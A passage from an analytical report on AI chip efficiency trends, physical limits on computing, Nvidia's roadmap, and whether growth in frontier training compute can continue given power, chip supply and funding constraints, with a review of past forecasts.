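**Shorter numbers** are the largest single source of the gain from 2012 to 2024, accounting for about 41% of it on a logarithmic scale. The numbers shrank from 32 bits to 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four. Epoch AI's overview concludes that there is "little or no room to shrink further". Del Sozzo and colleagues also find further gains implausible, and calculate that mixing number formats, as Huang's law does, nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

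**Instructions that do more work** reduced the energy chips spend on overhead for each operation. Overhead is the work of fetching and decoding each instruction and its data. Dally puts it at 30 picojoules and a 16-bit multiply-add at 1.5, measured on an old 45 nm process, for a total of 31.5. The first tensor cores did 64 multiply-adds per instruction, using about 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. That is 2.2 picojoules per multiply-add, a 14-fold saving. But overhead is now only about a fifth of the total, so removing all of it would save little more.

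Skipping zeros doubled Nvidia's peak performance figures, but only for data in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Most programs lack such data unless someone prepares the model for it. Rubin's compression adds a factor of only 1.4.

Smaller transistors gave a factor of three in 12 years, or about 10% a year. They can keep contributing at that rate for as long as manufacturers keep shrinking them, but Dennard scaling once gave nearly a factor of three in a single generation.

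**More silicon per package** is another gain that can repeat. Lithography machines can print chips of only a little over 8 square centimetres, and the H100 was nearly that large. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon of about that size, called dies, in one package. Doubling the silicon doubles the speed, but it also roughly doubles the manufacturing cost and the power, so it doesn't improve efficiency on its own.

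Shortening numbers is closely parallel to shortening pipeline stages in the 1990s, which supplied about half of the growth in clock speed until designers had little left to cut. In both cases anyone could have looked up how much room remained. Unlike shorter stages, which made processors hotter, shorter numbers save energy, so efficiency will lose one of its main sources of growth when numbers stop shrinking.

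### Two projections to 2030

Alongside Dally's 5,000-fold gain in speed, efficiency rose 1,250-fold, or 81% a year. Without the factor of 32 from shorter numbers, efficiency rose 39-fold, or 36% a year. Both projections start from Rubin, which trains models at 35 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic on about 2 kilowatts, or about 17 teraflop/s per watt.

| Projection | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Teraflop/s per watt in January 2030 |
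|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trend | 81% | 10.8-fold | About 180 |
| Without shorter numbers | 36% | 3.4-fold | About 58 |

Rubin is a small test of the two rates, because Blackwell already used 4-bit numbers. Blackwell reached 10 teraflop/s per watt in March 2024. Extrapolating over the 22 months until Rubin's announcement gives 29 teraflop/s per watt at the overall trend's rate and 17 at the lower rate. Rubin's actual figure is between 15 and 19.

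One generation is not much evidence, but older chips improved at a similar rate. The A100 of 2020 could do 4-bit integer arithmetic, and figures in Dally's slides for a 2022 ACM talk imply that it did 3.1 teraflop/s per watt, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Efficiency grew 35% a year from the A100 to Blackwell. So with the number format held fixed, efficiency has grown by about 30% a year since tensor cores arrived.

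If each halving of the number of bits helped as much as in Dally's account, chips would have to move from 4-bit numbers to about 2-bit ones to stay on the overall trend until 2030. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each halving doubles a chip's speed, they would need numbers close to a single bit.

A more pessimistic forecaster could also remove the 12.5-fold gain from better instructions. That leaves growth of about 10% a year, which gives 25 teraflop/s per watt in 2030. This is probably too low, because the 16-bit figures kept growing by 28% a year after the tensor cores had delivered most of that gain.

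### Forecasts of a hard limit

Two forecasts from the early 2020s tried to calculate where progress would stop. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) forecast that GPUs would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at a peak between 10^14 and 10^15 flop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, not counting tensor cores.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables, transistor size and the number of cores, explained nearly all the growth in speed. They then extended both trends until each hit a limit:

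- Transistors shrink until their smallest dimension is somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The median date for this was 2030.
- After that, designers can still add cores by building each from fewer transistors, until they reach roughly the lowest number ever used per core. The median date was 2033.

Chips have already reached the forecast range of speeds, although the forecast dates are still in the future. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10^14 flop/s in December 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese company Biren had announced a chip with 2.6 × 10^14 flop/s in 2022. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 is just below the range, at 0.8 × 10^14 flop/s. Nvidia used its transistors for tensor cores instead, which give the chip 2.5 × 10^15 flop/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

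The forecast may therefore turn out right about 32-bit speed but still be a poor guide to AI chips, whose makers had stopped competing on it. It also left out stacked chips and treated larger chips as unimportant because they do not make computing cheaper.

Ho and colleagues asked how much computing a joule can buy with conventional silicon circuits. They worked upwards from the smallest parts:

1. Switching one transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules.
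2. A 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. A bare multiplier needs about 300, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time.
3. Each switch also charges a wire between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.
4. Drawing random values from all these ranges and adding up the energy gives a distribution of possible limits.

The middle of that distribution is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold.

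Ho and colleagues gave no date for reaching their limit, a 200-fold gain in efficiency over the 2022 chip. Chips would reach it in 2038 if efficiency grew 40% a year, and in about 2044 at 28%. They are still far from it. Blackwell is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin is still about 280 times below the limit, because real chips gain much less from short numbers than Ho and colleagues assumed. Blackwell does 4-bit operations about four times as fast as 16-bit ones, not 16 times as they assumed.

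The weakest assumption is the voltage. Wires use most of the energy in the model, and their energy grows with the square of the voltage. The middle of the assumed range is about 0.25 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, and that difference alone cuts the wires' energy by a factor of eight. Supply voltage has fallen only from about 1.1 volts to 0.7 in the two decades since Dennard scaling ended. If it stays at 0.7, the room for improvement shrinks to roughly 25-fold, and chips would reach that limit between about 2032 and 2035.

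Ho and colleagues left out leakage, which would have seemed strange in 2005. In the early 2000s, the ITRS had projected that leakage would dominate processor power by the end of the decade. It did not, partly because chip makers switched in the 2010s to transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that the gate surrounds on three sides. A chip with 80 billion of the older transistors, as many as the H100 has, would leak about 520 watts. Ho and colleagues estimate that the same number of newer transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

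Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly estimates that about a hundredfold improvement remains possible with present technology. According to 2023 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, larger gains would require reversible computing, the approach that DeBenedictis proposed for zettaflop machines.

### What Nvidia plans after 2026

Nvidia publishes its plans two or three years ahead. In March 2025 its roadmap listed Rubin for the second half of 2026 with 50 petaflop/s and 288 gigabytes of memory, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Nvidia announced the chip in January 2026 with the same figures. The roadmap was reliable one generation ahead, as the ITRS had been for its first few years.

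The next chip on that roadmap is Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027 with 100 petaflop/s. This is twice Rubin's speed, but it comes from four large dies instead of two, so each die would be no faster than Rubin's. If each die also draws the same power, efficiency will not improve between January 2026 and late 2027, when the lower projection is about 29 teraflop/s per watt.

Feynman is due to follow in 2028. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*, an unsigned web article, describes it as a 1.6 nm chip that uses silicon photonics to send data as light. Feynman would have to be much more efficient than Rubin Ultra to bring Nvidia back to the lower projection.

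The best argument for continued growth is that chips still use so much energy moving data. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory uses more energy than 500 operations on 16-bit numbers, according to Ho and colleagues. Packages that hold more dies and memory, and optical links between them, can reduce this energy use even if the arithmetic circuits never improve.

Peak speed does not reflect all gains in AI chip performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work per unit of peak speed, mainly because of faster memory and faster connections between chips.

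Designers can also lower the voltage if they accept slower circuits. Dally's 2024 slides describe a tiny Nvidia test chip for 4-bit arithmetic that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt at 0.46 volts, with half of its input values equal to zero. That is nearly five times Blackwell's best figure. But the test chip's clock runs at 152 MHz at its lowest voltage and 1,760 MHz at its highest, so a chip that always ran at the lowest voltage would need more than ten times as much silicon to match the speed at the highest.

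Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, more skipped zeros and less data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models. He works for the company that sells the chips, and he gave no date. A tenfold gain would sustain growth of 36% a year from 2024 until about 2032.

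## Can the growth of training compute be extrapolated?

Training compute, the total number of operations that go into training an AI model, can probably be extrapolated for two or three more years but not for ten. For the largest language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chips, electricity and money have all grown more slowly. Companies have made up much of the difference by training for longer, but they will soon be unable to extend training any further.

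### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these has grown since 2018.

| Ingredient | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |

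On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6-fold a year, but the models' training compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since it doesn't know all three factors for every model. The fivefold figure covers only the years since 2020 and has a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

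Of the three factors, run length has the clearest limit. A company that trained one model for two years would finish with two-year-old methods on outdated chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Without longer runs, the other two factors give growth of 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's total stock of Nvidia chips has been growing.

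### When one run would need a gigawatt

Borkar's 1999 method of extending all related trends together also works for training compute. A run's power draw is its compute divided by its length and by the chips' energy efficiency. So the growth factor for power is the growth factor for compute divided by those for efficiency and run length.

The extrapolation starts from Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Its training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations and was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in early 2026. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis then had about 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. These figures are consistent, since 200,000 H100s running at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second each, would finish the run in about 88 days.

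The table assumes that efficiency grows 40% a year, Epoch AI's rate for leading chips.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in run length | Growth in power | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.3 | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 5 | None | 3.6 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.9 | 2027 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 2.5 | None | 1.8 | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |

The first row cannot hold until 2032, because an 88-day run that gets 1.53 times longer every year would last a full year by late 2028. After that, power would have to grow as in the second row, and it would reach 100 gigawatts in 2031.

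Data centres now exist that use about a gigawatt, roughly as much power as a million American homes. In September 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, whose computers drew an estimated 946 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 45 times the power of the Frontier supercomputer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. This matches the rate in the first row, but it shows only that builders have kept up so far.

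A hundred gigawatts is about a fifth of average US electricity use, and more than all the world's AI chips drew in mid-2026. No company will get that much power for one training run by 2031 unless AI has transformed the economy first. Spreading the run over several sites avoids the limits of any one grid connection but doesn't reduce the total power needed. Fivefold growth therefore has to end, though it is unclear from this calculation whether it will end in 2028 or 2031.

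*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in April 2025 that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by mid-2030, assuming that power doubles every year. Builders are slightly ahead of that pace. Doubling every year from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 gives about 850 megawatts for September 2026, less than Colossus 2's computers alone need.

Exascale machines were held to 20 megawatts by a budget rule that electricity should not cost more than the computer. AI companies can ignore that rule. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1-gigawatt data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over five years. At the Department of Energy's rate of $1 million per megawatt a year, its electricity costs about $1.1 billion a year, so doubling the price of power would add only about 14% to the total annual cost.

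### Forecasts that the trend would last, or end

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018, was the first widely read measurement. It reported that the compute of the largest runs had grown about tenfold a year, or 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI thought this could go on for "several more years". It noted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. OpenAI's Greg Brockman then told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years using proven technology.

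The trend was already ending. The table compares later models with a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero and rises tenfold a year.

| Model | Released | Operations | Operations on the 2018 trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^25 | 200-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^28 | 2,000-fold |
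| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^30 | 18,000-fold |

GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Extrapolating the trend to mid-2023, when Brockman's five years ended, gives nearly 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used.

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* when the trend would become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that training AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. He assumed that the US government might spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The cost of the largest run would reach that limit, 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, in five to six years. A company with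 $20 billion to spend would have to stop after about four. Even if special hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could not last more than about ten years.

Carey described these dates as upper bounds and warned that growth might stop earlier, as it did. The calculation was correct, but even its earliest date was several years too late. Companies in 2018 were nowhere near willing to spend $20 billion on one model, and the trend broke when it reached the amount they were willing to spend.

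Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At Google's prices, a model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, $3.5 billion by October 2022 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027. They also estimated that by December 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many accelerators as they counted, this would happen only one year later.

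They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop suddenly. Both conclusions were right. GPT-3 was 5.5 times below even their line, which was much lower than one drawn from AlphaGo Zero.

Lohn and Musser's third argument has held up poorly. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the traffic between chips, which have to keep exchanging results when a model is too big for one chip. The biggest run they described used 4,480 graphics processors. Three years later xAI had 200,000 in one cluster. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a reader who concluded from the paper that training compute was close to its ceiling would have been badly wrong.

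In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four constraints: power, chip production, data, and the unavoidable delays in passing signals between chips. Power and chip production were the tightest, but it concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, such a run would surpass GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-2.

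Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run about 5,000 times as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 27 megawatts. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit numbers would halve power use, and that the run would last three times as long. That gives 27 × 5,000 / 24, or about 5.6 gigawatts.

This forecast has been accurate so far. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10^26 operations for July 2025, which is what Grok 4 used. There is little evidence after that, because companies rarely disclose the training compute of their closed models. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run of December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 operations, but nobody outside the companies can confirm whether a run of that size has happened.

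### Chips, grid connections and borrowing

The trends that supply training compute now look like this, by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 |
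| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 |
| Power of the largest data centre | 2.3 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 |

The rates are consistent with one another. The growth in the largest site's capacity divided by the growth in its power is 1.4, which matches the growth in chip efficiency. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so 1.7-fold growth in spending buys about 2.5 times as much computing. But Epoch AI produced nearly all of these figures, so a mistake in how it converts chips into computing power would affect several rows at once.

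Chip sales matter most in the long run, because training can only use chips that have been made. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures.

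Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the late step that joins the memory stacks to the processor, as the limits on chip production in 2025, rather than the processor dies. Supply can still jump, as it did when Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. But demand has been growing faster, and the price of renting a graphics processor rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

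Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated the lead times in 2025:

- Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months.
- A data centre that costs $3 billion takes one to two years.
- A very large data centre with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years.
- Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a leading-edge one takes four to five.

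Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI assumed that investors would want to see returns from one step before paying for the next. OpenAI's computing stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times moved the projected date to about 2035.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared in spending yet. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Builders have also been faster than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 it expected Hyperion to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would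 draw about 2.3 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency.

Waits for grid connections have delayed some data centres and led the developers of others to seek their own power. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and environmental reviews took another 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. xAI avoided part of this delay in Memphis by bringing in gas turbines. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so most of the power plants, grid links and buildings that will matter in 2028 are already under way. A two-year forecast of training compute is therefore fairly safe, as two-year forecasts were for the chip roadmaps.

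Funding is harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If that spending kept growing 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or 6% to 7% of world output. As of June, the five largest spenders, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course to be spending more on equipment and buildings by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI nevertheless judged in August, after studying Anthropic's plans, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

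Extrapolating from the cost of a single training run gives a similar date. Training Grok 4 took 88 days on 200,000 chips, which is about 420 million chip-hours, or around $850 million at $2 per chip-hour. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would pass $400 billion in mid-2030.

Leading companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.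 After that they can grow only as fast as the industry, and continuing to quadruple every year would require total spending to more than double annually.

The limits on run length, market share, power and money therefore all fall between about 2028 and 2031. Growth in training compute will probably drop to two- or threefold a year in that period. If it had dropped to 2.5-fold a year right after Grok 4, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would come in early 2032, a year or two later than in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

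### The opposite error

Recent AI forecasts have often been too low, which is a reason for caution about predicting a slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they promised in six months took between six and eighteen.

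Todd's forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Shorter-range forecasts have been better. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found the median almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). The forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62% against 82%).

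Some fast forecasts were also slightly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project reviews its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI develops extremely quickly. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 0.66 to 1.04 times the scenario's pace, depending on the version of the forecast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast.

These results matter for compute mainly through revenue, which pays for the chips. Carey's $20 billion ceiling was reasonable for a company with 2018's income, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If models earn that much, forecasters who assume fixed budgets will predict the end of the trend too early.

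But 18 months is a short record, and the forecasts Todd scored were about capability and revenue, not whether power or chip supply would hold up. When Intel's engineers predicted 20 to 30 GHz processors in 2001, they had also just seen their old forecast beaten sixfold. Todd's results are a good reason to push the expected date of a slowdown back by a year or two, but not to expect a 100-gigawatt training run.

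### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

Capability is related to training compute, but the two don't always grow at the same rate. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models gained 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterward. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This change in method raised the pace, partly by using more compute each time someone runs the model, while the growth rate of training compute did not more than double.

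Better algorithms also let companies do more with the same compute. Lohn and Musser noted that matching AlexNet in 2018 took a twenty-fifth of the operations it had taken in 2012, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. They thought this was too slow to replace the growth in compute. Progress on language models seems to have been faster, and the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and smaller profit margins.

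If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, capability might advance at about 74% of its old pace. This rough calculation assumes that better algorithms continue to be worth a threefold increase in compute each year, and that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the two multiplied together. Their combined growth would then fall from 15-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI expected that fewer or smaller experiments would make new ideas harder to find. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, capability would advance at 57% of its old pace. A skill that used to double every seven months would then double about every twelve, compared with a little over nine if only compute growth slowed.

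AI systems could lessen this effect by doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month in 2026. But these agents compete with training for chips, and it is too early to tell whether they produce more algorithmic progress than the experiments they displace.

Slower growth in a company's total computing would also take time to affect its training runs. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, in that case, the company could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by moving chips over from other work, such as serving customers. The first sign of a shortage might therefore be higher prices or tighter usage limits, while new models still arrived on time.

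Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If buyers had then spent the same amount every year, and chips had delivered 49% more computing per dollar each year, the stock would still have grown 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Clock speeds could not keep growing in this way, because a processor that ran no faster than the last one added nothing to the speed of a single program.
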